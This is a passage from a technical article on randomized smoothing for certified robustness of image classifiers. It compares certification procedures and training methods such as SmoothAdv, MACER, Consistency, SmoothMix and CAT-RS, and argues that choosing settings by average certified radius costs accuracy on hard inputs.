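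The stated α also does not strictly hold for the algorithm as written. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that N is fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the pilot copies' labels to choose N and then counts those copies again in the final bound. Using fresh copies for the final count would restore the guarantee and add at most 1,000 copies per image when the maximum is 100,000.

### Cheaper certification and the original guarantee

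The same problem arises if someone runs CERTIFY, finds the radius disappointing and adds more copies, because the first test has already used up the whole failure probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals updated as the copies come in. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true p_A at once, so the user can stop at any time. One version updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2^k copies, so that the total is α.

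Confidence sequences keep the original guarantee and are fast for testing whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. If p_A is far from the value needed, a few copies are enough to decide. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed a version of this method at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard certification. Certified accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points at the five radii they report. Early stopping helps less with computing ACR, because ACR requires a radius for every image, and the radii of easy images keep growing with more copies.

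*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* also keeps the guarantee, with N = 10,000. It applies the full two-label formula, so it must also bound the runner-up label's probability. That normally means dividing α among all the classes (1,000 on ImageNet). The method instead uses a first batch of noisy copies to merge unlikely classes, so that only three to five groups share α. With three groups, this still lowers the ceiling on the certified radius from 3.20σ to 3.16σ, so the easiest images get slightly smaller radii.

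Two proposals from 2026 certify a new image without running the network on noisy copies of it. One, RRISE (Park and colleagues), trains a second network to predict the label frequencies from the clean image, then subtracts a fixed margin from the predicted top probability. The margin is chosen on held-out images so that the result is rarely too high. On CIFAR-10, RRISE's certified accuracy at radius zero was 70.3%, compared with 70.9% for standard certification with 10,000 noisy copies. Preparing the second network takes about as much computation as certifying 50,000 images in the standard way.

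RRISE's guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's. CERTIFY limits the chance of error for every individual image, while RRISE limits it only on average over images drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, an assumption that an attacker who chooses the inputs can break. Park and colleagues ran their main comparison with a failure probability of 0.25 for every method, instead of the usual 0.001. The fixed margin also limits the radius. A margin of 0.01, for example, would cap it at 2.33σ, which would reduce the ACR most for networks with many easy images.

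Lin and colleagues approximate the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear around the clean image. They then derive an approximate distribution over the label probabilities and draw 100,000 samples from it. Drawing these samples takes almost no computation. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certifying an image took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

This method does not keep the guarantee, because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. That difference can be large. In the paper's results for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise and certified at σ = 0.5, standard certification gives 8.4% certified accuracy at radius zero, and the new method gives 85.4%. If p_A were above 0.5 for 85% of the images, standard certification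 with 100,000 noisy copies would certify nearly all of them. Most of the extra certificates therefore can't be valid for the smoothed classifier.

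## How do training methods enlarge the certified radius?

With the noise level and the number of noise samples fixed, a network's certified radius can grow only if the network labels more noisy copies of an input correctly, so training is the main way to raise the ACR. Gradient-based training cannot maximise the ACR directly because the ACR depends on counts of correct labels. A tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves these counts unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Training methods therefore optimise smoother substitutes. The best-known methods are SmoothAdv (2019), MACER (2020), Consistency (2020), SmoothMix (2021) and CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin introduced in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022).

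All five methods use the probability the network assigns to each label, as well as the most probable label. Let q_i be the probability it assigns to the correct label on noisy copy i.

### Where Gaussian training stops helping

Gaussian training minimises the average of −log q_i over the m copies. As the network's score for the correct label on a copy rises, the loss on that copy falls at a rate of 1 − q_i. This rate, called the pull below, measures how strongly the copy influences training. It is 0.9 when q_i = 0.1 and 0.001 when q_i = 0.999, so hard images dominate training.

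Under Gaussian training, the network also learns little from easy images. If an image has p_A = 0.999, the network sees 600 noisy copies of it over 150 passes through the training data, at four copies per pass, and mislabels fewer than one on average. Raising p_A to 0.9999 would add 0.63σ to the radius, but the network has almost no mislabelled copies to learn this from. The newer methods all keep the network learning from such images.

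### Attacking the image: SmoothAdv

SmoothAdv makes each image harder before training on it. For a training image x, Salman and colleagues search within an L2 distance ε for the perturbed image x' that maximises

−log( (1/m) Σ q_i(x') ),

where q_i(x') is the probability of the correct label on x' with the i-th noise sample added. On CIFAR-10 the search takes 2 to 10 gradient steps. The network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image, with the usual cross-entropy loss and the original label.

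The SmoothAdv attack has to average the copies' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averaged the copies' losses instead, and it worked poorly. Suppose two copies have correct-class probabilities of q = 0.9 and q = 0.001. Lowering the second to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 1.15, but the network already mislabelled that copy, so the vote does not change. The average probability only falls from 0.4505 to 0.4501, so SmoothAdv gains almost nothing.

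SmoothAdv attacks every image, whether or not the smoothed classifier gets it right. The effect still differs greatly between easy and hard images. An attack of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ε/σ, which is 2 when ε = 1.0 and σ = 0.5. In the worst case, the share of mislabelled copies changes as follows:

| p_A before the attack | Mislabelled before | Mislabelled after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 99% |
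| 0.6 | 40% | 96% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 14% |

The easy image now gives the network up to 140 times as many errors to learn from, while the image at 0.3 gives it at most 1.4 times as many. Training on a misclassified image still moves the network towards the correct label, but it uses a version of the image that is even harder to recognise than the original.

A larger ε lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* reports results for two SmoothAdv networks at σ = 0.5 that differ mainly in ε. Raising ε from 1.0 to about 2.0 increased the ACR from 0.689 to 0.717 but cut accuracy at radius zero from 64.4% to 53.1%. Choosing ε by ACR would therefore mean accepting the lower accuracy. The attacks also slow training, which took 23.1 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 for Gaussian training.

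### Rewarding the radius: MACER

Zhai and colleagues dropped the attack and put the radius itself into the loss. They separate two kinds of failure: a wrong prediction, and a correct prediction whose radius is too small. Cross-entropy deals with wrong predictions, and a second term, called a hinge, deals with small radii. The loss for one image is

−log q̄ + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1[correct].

Here q̄ is the average probability of the correct label over the noisy copies, and ξ is Φ⁻¹(q̄) minus Φ⁻¹ of the average probability of the strongest wrong label. The quantity σξ/2 is the theorem's two-label radius, computed from these averages. The constant λ sets the weight of the hinge, and γ sets its cut-off. The last factor is 1 if the correct label has the highest average probability, and 0 otherwise.

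This factor removes the hinge term for misclassified images. At each training step, the algorithm adds the hinge only for the correctly classified images in the batch and uses cross-entropy alone for the rest. An image with average probabilities of 0.4 for the true class and 0.3 for each of two others counts as correct here, although CERTIFY would abstain on it.

The cut-off γ keeps the gradients of very easy images from exploding. Once ξ reaches γ, the term is zero and training no longer rewards a larger radius for that image. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ. That is above the 3.81σ that CERTIFY can certify with 100,000 copies, so training can reward a larger radius across the whole range that counts towards the ACR. In practice the term can reach zero earlier, because the averages come from only 16 copies on CIFAR-10. If the network is almost certain about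 all 16, the term is zero for that step even if the image's true p_A is lower.

A simplified case shows how much the hinge changes the balance. Suppose there are two labels and the network gives the correct one the same probability on every copy. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the values that Zhai and colleagues used together, the pulls are:

| Probability of the correct label | Pull from cross-entropy | Pull from the hinge |
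|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.59 |
| above 0.99997 | below 0.00003 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy alone, the image at 0.4 pulls 60 times as hard as the one at 0.99. With the hinge, the image at 0.99 pulls slightly harder. The total pull also jumps from 0.5 to about 1.75 as an image crosses 0.5, so the images that MACER favours most are those it has only just got right. (The actual method also sharpens the probabilities inside the hinge, so that their average is closer to p_A. The table leaves this out.)

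MACER's published lead over SmoothAdv partly reflects the test images used. Its average certified radius of 0.726 at σ = 0.5 came from 500 consecutive CIFAR-10 images. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* measured 0.691 for MACER on all 10,000 test images, below the 0.717 of the better SmoothAdv network.

### Training towards the network's own prediction: Consistency and SmoothMix

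SmoothAdv and MACER both use an average probability in place of the vote, and the two can differ. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every copy wins every vote, so p_A = 1. With two labels, MACER's formula would still give it a radius of only 0.25σ. The Consistency method instead rewards agreement between copies. Its loss on copy i is

CE(F_i, y) + λ · CE(F_i, F̄),

where CE is cross-entropy, F_i is the network's list of label probabilities on the copy, y is the true label, and F̄ is the average of the lists over all copies. Two copies per image are enough, so training took only 8.7 hours on the hardware where SmoothAdv took 23.1.

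The second term does not use the true label. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* justifies this with an upper bound, which shows that few correct predictions can have a small radius if the smoothed classifier's top label wins nearly every vote. The bound holds whether the top label is right or wrong, and only the first term favours the right one. If the network labels most noisy copies of a cat "dog", the second term makes it predict "dog" more consistently.

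The second term adds a penalty for disagreement between the copies to a penalty for uncertainty in their average. Suppose again that there are two labels, and that the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.3 on both copies. The copies agree, so the disagreement penalty has no effect. With λ = 10, the uncertainty penalty pulls towards the wrong label with a strength of 1.78, while cross-entropy pulls towards the correct one with a strength of 0.7. If the probability of the correct label were 0.7, both would pull towards the correct label. In their experiments with this method, however, Jeong, Kim and Shin gave the uncertainty penalty its own weight of 0.5, and at that weight cross-entropy has the stronger pull in the first example.

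On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adding the uncertainty penalty to the disagreement penalty at σ = 1.0 and λ = 20 raised the ACR from 1.713 to 1.750 but lowered accuracy at radius zero from 94.0% to 92.5%. Gaussian training had a lower ACR, 1.620, but a higher accuracy, 96.4%. With λ = 40, certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius reported. That is about the share of the most common digit, and a classifier that always predicted that digit would have the same ACR, 0.432. Training had produced a constant classifier, whose predictions never disagree under noise.

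SmoothMix starts from a different observation. Jeong and colleagues attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 and found that it was more confident about the attacked images than about the originals. On clean images, the correct label had an average probability of 66%. After attacks of size 3.0, the strongest wrong label averaged 72%, and at size 5.0 it averaged 82%. They argued that such confident regions near an image take up space that could have gone to its certified radius. For each training image, SmoothMix does the following:

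1. Run a SmoothAdv-style attack with no fixed limit on the distance. At σ = 0.5 it takes four steps of length 1.0, so it can end up as far as 4.0 from the image.
2. Blend the original and attacked images, with a random share w of the attacked one between 0 and 0.5.
3. Train on noisy copies of the blend. The target is (1 − w) times the network's own average prediction on the original, plus w times equal probabilities for all labels.
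4. Add this loss, with a weight of 5 on CIFAR-10, to the Gaussian training loss on the original.

The blend stops halfway because some attacked images still look like the original class, and training the network to be unsure about them could do harm.

The target for the blend comes from the network's prediction, even when the image is misclassified. Suppose the network gives a cat image 80% probability of being "dog" and 10% of being "cat". With ten labels and w = 0.3, the target is 59% "dog" and 10% "cat". The network learns to be less sure of "dog" near this image, but only the Gaussian training loss teaches it to favour "cat".

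An optional setting replaces every original image with the result of the first attack step and keeps the true label. This adds much of the effect of SmoothAdv with little extra computation. At σ = 0.5, it raised the ACR from 0.715 to 0.737 and lowered accuracy at radius zero from 65.0% to 61.8%.

Jeong and colleagues noticed part of the problem with ACR. At σ = 0.25, SmoothMix and Consistency had almost the same ACR (0.553 and 0.552), although SmoothMix's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher. They attributed this to the small radii of the newly correct images and recommended reading certified accuracy alongside ACR, but kept ACR as a main score.

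### A different loss for easy and hard images: CAT-RS

CAT-RS adjusts how much robustness it trains for on each image. It draws M noisy copies of the image, normally four, and then draws a random number K from a binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p_A. K represents the number of copies that the network would typically classify correctly, and it determines which of two losses applies.

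The bottom-K loss sorts the copies by cross-entropy and trains only on the K with the lowest loss:

L_low = (1/M) × (sum of the K smallest cross-entropy losses).

The algorithm leaves out the copies that are hardest for the network to classify, which it usually mislabels. These copies would have the most influence in Gaussian training. If K = 0, the algorithm still keeps the easiest copy, because otherwise an image that the network has not yet learned might never contribute to training.

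The worst-case loss applies only when K = M. For each copy, it searches for a nearby noise sample, within an L2 distance ε (1.0 on CIFAR-10), on which the network's prediction differs most from a target. It then trains on the worst result among the M copies:

L_high = max over i, and over δ* within ε of δ_i, of KL(F(x + δ*), ŷ).

Here δ_i is the i-th noise sample, F gives the network's label probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A separate network, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of the image, and the target ŷ is the share of copies it assigns to each label. An ambiguous image therefore gets a less certain target. SmoothAdv moves the image once for all copies, whereas CAT-RS moves each noise sample separately.

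The full loss is L_low + λ · 1[K = M] · L_high. With four copies, the worst-case term is active with probability p_A⁴, which is 0.25⁴ = 0.4% at p_A = 0.25 and 0.99⁴ = 96% at p_A = 0.99. The true p_A is unknown during training, so the algorithm estimates it as the share of the same four copies that the network gets right. This estimate is rough and switches the term on more often:

| p_A | Trains on one copy only | Worst-case term active | Active when p_A is estimated |
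|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.99 | below 0.1% | 96% | 97% |

The second and third columns assume that p_A is known. Even with the estimate, the term is active about 29 times as often at 0.99 as at 0.25.

Jeong, Kim and Shin present this as a way to protect hard images. They argue that some noisy copies may be so unclear that the network could label them correctly only by memorising the noise, which would make it less accurate on other images. Lowering the demands on hard images should therefore increase the radii of easy ones while "reducing the risk of deteriorating the accuracy at low-confidence samples".

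The CAT-RS paper's own results support this claim only in part. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matches the 44% accuracy of Gaussian training at radius zero, while SmoothAdv, Consistency and SmoothMix reach 40% or 41%. On CIFAR-10 images degraded by fog, blur and similar effects, CAT-RS has an average accuracy of 70.1% at σ = 0.25, compared with 64.4% for Gaussian training. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, however, its accuracy at radius zero is 62.3%, below Gaussian training (65.7%), Consistency (64.3%) and SmoothAdv (65.3%), even though SmoothAdv attacks every hard image.

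One likely reason is that, for a hard image, the bottom-K loss removes both the worst-case search and most of the noisy copies that the network misclassifies, which Gaussian training would have learned from. At p_A = 0.25, the network trains on an average of 1.3 copies out of four. That may be sensible if the image is unrecognisable under noise, but it also makes it harder for the network to learn images that it could have learned with more training.

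### How strongly do easy and hard images influence training?

Sun and colleagues measured this influence through gradients. For an individual image, the gradient of the loss shows how the network's weights would change to reduce the loss on that image, and its norm is the size of the change. They averaged the norms separately for easy and hard images, divided at p_A = 0.5. These are the results for CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5:

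| Method | Easy-to-hard ratio | Average norm, hard images | Average norm, easy images | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.45 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 7.1 | 30.5 | 0.76 |

The measurements do not include MACER. All four newer methods give easy images more relative influence than Gaussian training does, but only CAT-RS gives them more influence than hard images, with a ratio of 4.28. This fits the design of its loss, which applies the attack only to easy images and drops difficult copies of hard ones.

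The averages are per image, so each group's total also depends on its size. About 69% of test images are easy for the Gaussian-trained network and 62% for CAT-RS. If the same shares held in training, the summed norms for easy and hard images would be about equal under Gaussian training, while under CAT-RS the sum for easy images would be about seven times the sum for hard ones.

Sun and colleagues also measured how attacks change gradient norms. They took noisy copies that a network labelled correctly and changed the noise, without changing its length, until the network mislabelled them or the attack ran out of steps. They left already mislabelled copies unchanged. Before the attack, easy images had much smaller gradient norms than hard ones. The attack raised the norms of easy images to a level similar to those of hard ones. This supports the explanation that attacks increase the influence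 of easy images by supplying errors that random noise rarely produces.

However, the ratio does not rise steadily with ACR. It falls from 1.00 to 0.78 between SmoothAdv and Consistency, while ACR rises from 0.68 to 0.72. The rank correlation across the five networks is 0.7, and a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time. The ratio also does not predict how many images a network gets right. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix have almost the same ratio, but in the same study SmoothAdv's accuracy at radius zero is nearly five percentage points higher.

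Gradient norms are hard to interpret partly because they don't show direction. In Consistency and SmoothMix, some of the gradient from a misclassified image can reinforce the wrong label, yet using the norm counts it as attention to a hard image. Gradients from different images can also cancel, so a group with large individual norms may have little combined effect on the weights. The cut-off at 0.5 also puts an image with p_A = 0.51 in the same group as one with 0.9999, although MACER's loss, for example, treats them very differently.

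The measurement also describes networks that have already been trained. An image counts as hard if the trained network gets it wrong, which may happen because the image had little influence during training or because no method would have learned it. The gradients cannot distinguish between these explanations, but experiments that remove hard images from training can at least show what happens without their influence.

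## How much accuracy on hard inputs is lost?

On CIFAR-10, the training methods that raise ACR also leave more test images without a correct certified prediction. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, CAT-RS certifies 5 to 8 percentage points fewer images at radius zero than Gaussian training. The gap is only 0.3 to 4 points against an older Gaussian baseline trained on fewer noisy copies. The losses are also smaller on ImageNet, but the usual sample of 500 test images is too small to measure them well.

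### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues compared 110-layer residual networks at three noise levels, with N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. They used the original researchers' networks where these were public and trained the rest themselves. The last column gives certified accuracy at the largest radius they report for each noise level.

| σ | Method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Largest radius |
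|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% (at 0.75) |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% (at 0.75) |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 4.8% (at 1.75) |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 20.6% (at 1.75) |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 2.3% (at 2.5) |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 14.2% (at 2.5) |

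At radius zero, CAT-RS loses 5.0, 6.4 and 8.3 points of accuracy at the three noise levels, from lowest to highest, and the number of images without a correct certificate grows by 27%, 20% and 17%. At the largest radii, CAT-RS gains 12 to 16 points.

Losses of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, even if we treat the two networks' errors as independent. Randomness in training also seems to matter little. Sun and colleagues ran their own method three times and found a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points at radius zero.

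The other methods show the same pattern. Each cell gives certified accuracy at radius zero, followed by the ACR.

| Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% (0.486) | 68.7% (0.562) | 51.5% (0.534) |
| MACER | 78.7% (0.529) | 64.7% (0.680) | 39.5% (0.760) |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% (0.544) | 65.3% (0.684) | 43.7% (0.790) |
| Consistency | 75.8% (0.547) | 64.1% (0.716) | 45.7% (0.757) |
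| SmoothMix | 77.1% (0.543) | 60.6% (0.738) | 42.4% (0.788) |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% (0.562) | 62.3% (0.757) | 43.2% (0.815) |

At every noise level, all five methods have a higher ACR than Gaussian training but lower accuracy at radius zero. The smallest loss in accuracy is 2.6 points and the largest is 12.0, both for MACER. A higher ACR doesn't always come with a larger loss. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS has both a higher ACR and higher accuracy at radius zero than SmoothMix.

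### Where the curves cross

CAT-RS overtakes Gaussian training at a radius of about 0.20 for σ = 0.25, 0.29 for σ = 0.5 and 0.46 for σ = 1.0, estimated by linear interpolation between the published points. These radii correspond to p_A values of about 0.78, 0.72 and 0.68. Sun and colleagues report that Gaussian training beats every other method for p_A from 0.5 to around 0.65.

The accuracy figures also show how p_A is distributed. At σ = 0.5, the test images divide up as follows, ignoring the small error from sampling:

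| p_A | Gaussian | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 31.3% | 37.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.84 | 23.0% | 11.8% |
| 0.84 to 0.977 | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.977 to 0.9987 | 14.3% | 11.4% |
| above 0.9987 | 9.4% | 27.1% |

CAT-RS has about half as many images between 0.5 and 0.977, and more at both ends. Sun and colleagues' plots also cover the range below 0.5, where the newer methods have more images close to zero than Gaussian training does. Some of the extra failures are therefore well below 0.5.

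The lost accuracy barely lowers the ACR. At σ = 0.5, the area between the two accuracy curves is about 0.009 where Gaussian training leads and 0.204 where CAT-RS leads, so the ACR of CAT-RS is 0.195 higher. A loss of 640 correct certificates out of 10,000 images therefore offsets less than a twentieth of the gain at larger radii.

### One noise copy or four

Jeong and colleagues, who introduced CAT-RS, compared it with weaker Gaussian networks. Their table of training costs lists one noisy copy per image for Gaussian training and four for CAT-RS. Sun and colleagues gave Gaussian training four copies as well, because that is the standard setting for newer methods. The choice makes a large difference to certified accuracy at radius zero:

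| σ | Gaussian, one copy | Gaussian, four copies | CAT-RS | Loss against one copy | Loss against four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 81.3% | 76.3% | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 62.3% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | 47.1% | 51.5% | 43.2% | 3.9 | 8.3 |

With the one-copy baseline, CAT-RS overtakes Gaussian training at radii of only 0.01, 0.16 and 0.29. At σ = 0.25, MACER and SmoothMix beat that baseline even at radius zero, where Jeong and colleagues measured their accuracy at 79.5% and 77.1%. The claim that all the newer methods lose accuracy on hard images at every noise level therefore holds only against the stronger baseline.

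The two sets of Gaussian networks could differ for other reasons, but random variation between training runs probably isn't the main one. When Jeong and colleagues trained Gaussian networks at σ = 0.5 from five random starting points, the standard deviation of the ACR on 2,000 test images was 0.011, which is much smaller than the 0.037 difference between the two baselines.

A result from Zhai and colleagues also suggests that the number of copies matters. They trained MACER with 16 copies and the radius term switched off, which is close to Gaussian training. Certified accuracy at radius zero was 82% at σ = 0.25 and 69% at σ = 0.5, almost the same as with four copies in the table. This is only rough evidence, because they trained for almost three times as long and tested on 500 images.

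The four-copy baseline is the fairer one for CAT-RS because both methods then train on the same amount of noisy data, which isolates the effect of the loss function. On one graphics card, Jeong and colleagues needed 4.6 hours for one-copy Gaussian training and 25.3 hours for CAT-RS. If time grows in proportion to the number of copies, four-copy Gaussian training would take about 18 hours, so the baseline would still use less computing time than CAT-RS.

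The same baseline is less suitable for some of the other methods. Consistency and SmoothMix normally train on two copies, so a two-copy Gaussian network would be the natural comparison, and they probably lose less accuracy than the table shows. MACER uses 16 copies on CIFAR-10, so a baseline with four may have too few.

Sun and colleagues are not fully consistent in their choice of baseline when they test the parts of their method separately. They compare the results at σ = 0.5 with the older network that scores 65.7%, but use their stronger baseline at the other two noise levels.

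### Settings chosen for a high ACR

Part of the loss comes from how researchers pick a method's settings. For each competing method, Jeong and colleagues report the published settings with the highest ACR. Choosing settings this way can sacrifice a lot of accuracy for a very small gain in ACR.

The clearest example is in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, which gives CIFAR-10 results for two weights λ on the consistency term at σ = 0.5:

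| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one copy | 0.525 | 65.7% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 21.0% |

At λ = 10, the ACR rises by 0.200 and accuracy at radius zero falls by 0.9 points. Doubling λ to 20 adds only 0.012 more to the ACR and lowers accuracy at radius zero by another 5.8 points.

Zhai and colleagues found something similar for MACER at σ = 0.5. With the radius term switched off, the ACR was 0.515 and accuracy at radius zero was 69%. Giving the term a weight of 2 raised the ACR to 0.709, and accuracy was 70%. A weight of 4, which they used for their main results, raised the ACR only slightly more, to 0.726, but lowered accuracy to 66%. A difference of one or two points means little with 500 test images, but the smaller weight raised the ACR substantially with no visible loss of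 accuracy at radius zero.

The amount of accuracy SmoothMix loses also depends on which version of the network is tested. At σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues list a network with an ACR of 0.788 and 42.4% accuracy at radius zero, while Jeong and colleagues list one with an ACR of 0.773 and 45.1% accuracy. These accuracies are 9.1 and 6.4 points below the four-copy baseline's.

The published losses of accuracy on hard inputs are therefore larger than these training methods require. This is a further reason not to choose settings by ACR, and it makes the losses weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

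### Smaller networks and other datasets

Smaller networks lose more accuracy. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* repeats the σ = 0.5 comparison with a 20-layer network. At radius zero, SmoothAdv and MACER each score 4.0 points below Gaussian training, compared with 1.3 and 1.5 points below with the 110-layer network. Consistency with λ = 20 scores 10.3 points below, compared with 6.7. This may be because a small network has less capacity to be both accurate and robust, although the Gaussian-trained network's accuracy did not improve with the extra layers. It was 67.0% with 20 layers and 65.7% with 110.

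Jeong and colleagues also used a 20-layer network to test the parts of CAT-RS one at a time, on 1,000 test images at σ = 0.5:

| Training loss | ACR | Radius 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.523 | 66.2% |
| Drop the most difficult noisy copies | 0.508 | 67.0% |
| Gaussian, plus an attack on every image | 0.694 | 62.4% |
| Drop difficult copies, plus an attack on every image | 0.706 | 59.7% |
| Full CAT-RS, with the attack only on easy images | 0.710 | 57.7% |

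Dropping difficult copies does not lower accuracy by itself. The attack does, and dropping copies as well lowers it further. Accuracy falls again when the attack is limited to easy images, even though this step is meant to protect the hard ones. Together, the last two steps lower accuracy by 4.7 points and raise the ACR by 0.016. Each figure comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

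More noisy copies improve Gaussian training's accuracy at radius zero, but in the 20-layer tests CAT-RS fell from 61.2% with two copies to 57.7% with four and 54.7% with eight. The gap between the two methods therefore probably widens as the number of copies grows, so comparing them at the same number doesn't give a single answer.

CAT-RS also loses accuracy on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it scores 3.2 to 5.2 points below the Gaussian networks that Jeong and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap is only 0.7 points at each of the two noise levels they report.

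### ImageNet

Sun and colleagues report these results for existing methods on ImageNet:

| σ | Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.476 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.532 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 53.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% | 0.824 |
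| 0.5 | Consistency | 55.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 34.8% | 0% | 0.822 |
| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 54.6% | 50.0% | 43.4% | 37.8% | 0% | 0.846 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 9.0% | 0.875 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 40.3% | 37.0% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 15.2% | 1.040 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 41.6% | 37.4% | 32.6% | 28.0% | 14.2% | 0.982 |
| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 39.6% | 37.2% | 33.6% | 30.4% | 17.0% | 1.047 |
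| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 43.6% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 30.8% | 17.0% | 1.071 |

The losses at radius zero range from 0 to 4.0 points. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, every newer method is ahead of Gaussian training by the time the radius reaches 0.5. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv and SmoothMix overtake Gaussian training between radii 0.5 and 1.0. CAT-RS ties with Gaussian training at radius zero and is ahead at every other radius in the table.

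Sun and colleagues do not state how many ImageNet images they tested, but they almost certainly used 500 for most of these rows. Jeong and colleagues used 500 and report the same results for CAT-RS, rounded to whole percentages. Most of the figures are also multiples of 0.2%, which is one image in 500.

With 500 images, an accuracy of 43.6% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Because both networks classify the same images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √((D − d²)/n), where n is the number of images, d is the difference, and D is the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right. The papers do not report D, but the standard error would be 1.4 points if D were 10% and about 2.0 points if it were 20%. The largest loss in the table, 4.0 points for SmoothMix, would then be between 2.0 and 2.9 standard errors from zero. Most of the smaller losses could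 easily be due to the choice of test images.

The tie is just as uncertain. Both networks got 218 of 500 images right, and the 95% margin of error is about 3 to 4 points either way, so it is hard to rule out a loss as large as the 3.9 points that CAT-RS shows on CIFAR-10 against the one-copy baseline.

The ImageNet baseline may also be weak. The Gaussian ACRs of 0.733 and 0.875 match those in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, so Sun and colleagues probably used the same older public networks. CAT-RS was trained on two noisy copies of each ImageNet image. If the older networks were trained on only one, as on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian network also trained on two copies might well have outperformed CAT-RS.

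However, Zhai and colleagues found that MACER had higher accuracy at radius zero than Gaussian training on ImageNet at all three noise levels: 68% against 67%, 64% against 57% and 48% against 44%. Its ACR was higher too. Sun and colleagues leave MACER out of their ImageNet table. Zhai and colleagues' result shows that a higher ACR can go together with more correct predictions, but not that MACER's loss function improves accuracy, because MACER also used two noisy copies and 120 passes through the data instead of 90.

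### Did the same images get worse?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the newer methods reduce p_A on hard images. Their distributions support only the weaker claim that the newer networks have more images with a low p_A, because a distribution does not show which images these are.

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Gaussian training certifies 6,870 images at radius zero and CAT-RS certifies 6,230, a net loss of 640. CAT-RS might have lost exactly 640 images and gained none, or lost 1,000 and gained 360. The totals alone allow up to 3,770 lost and 3,130 gained, although that extreme is implausible.

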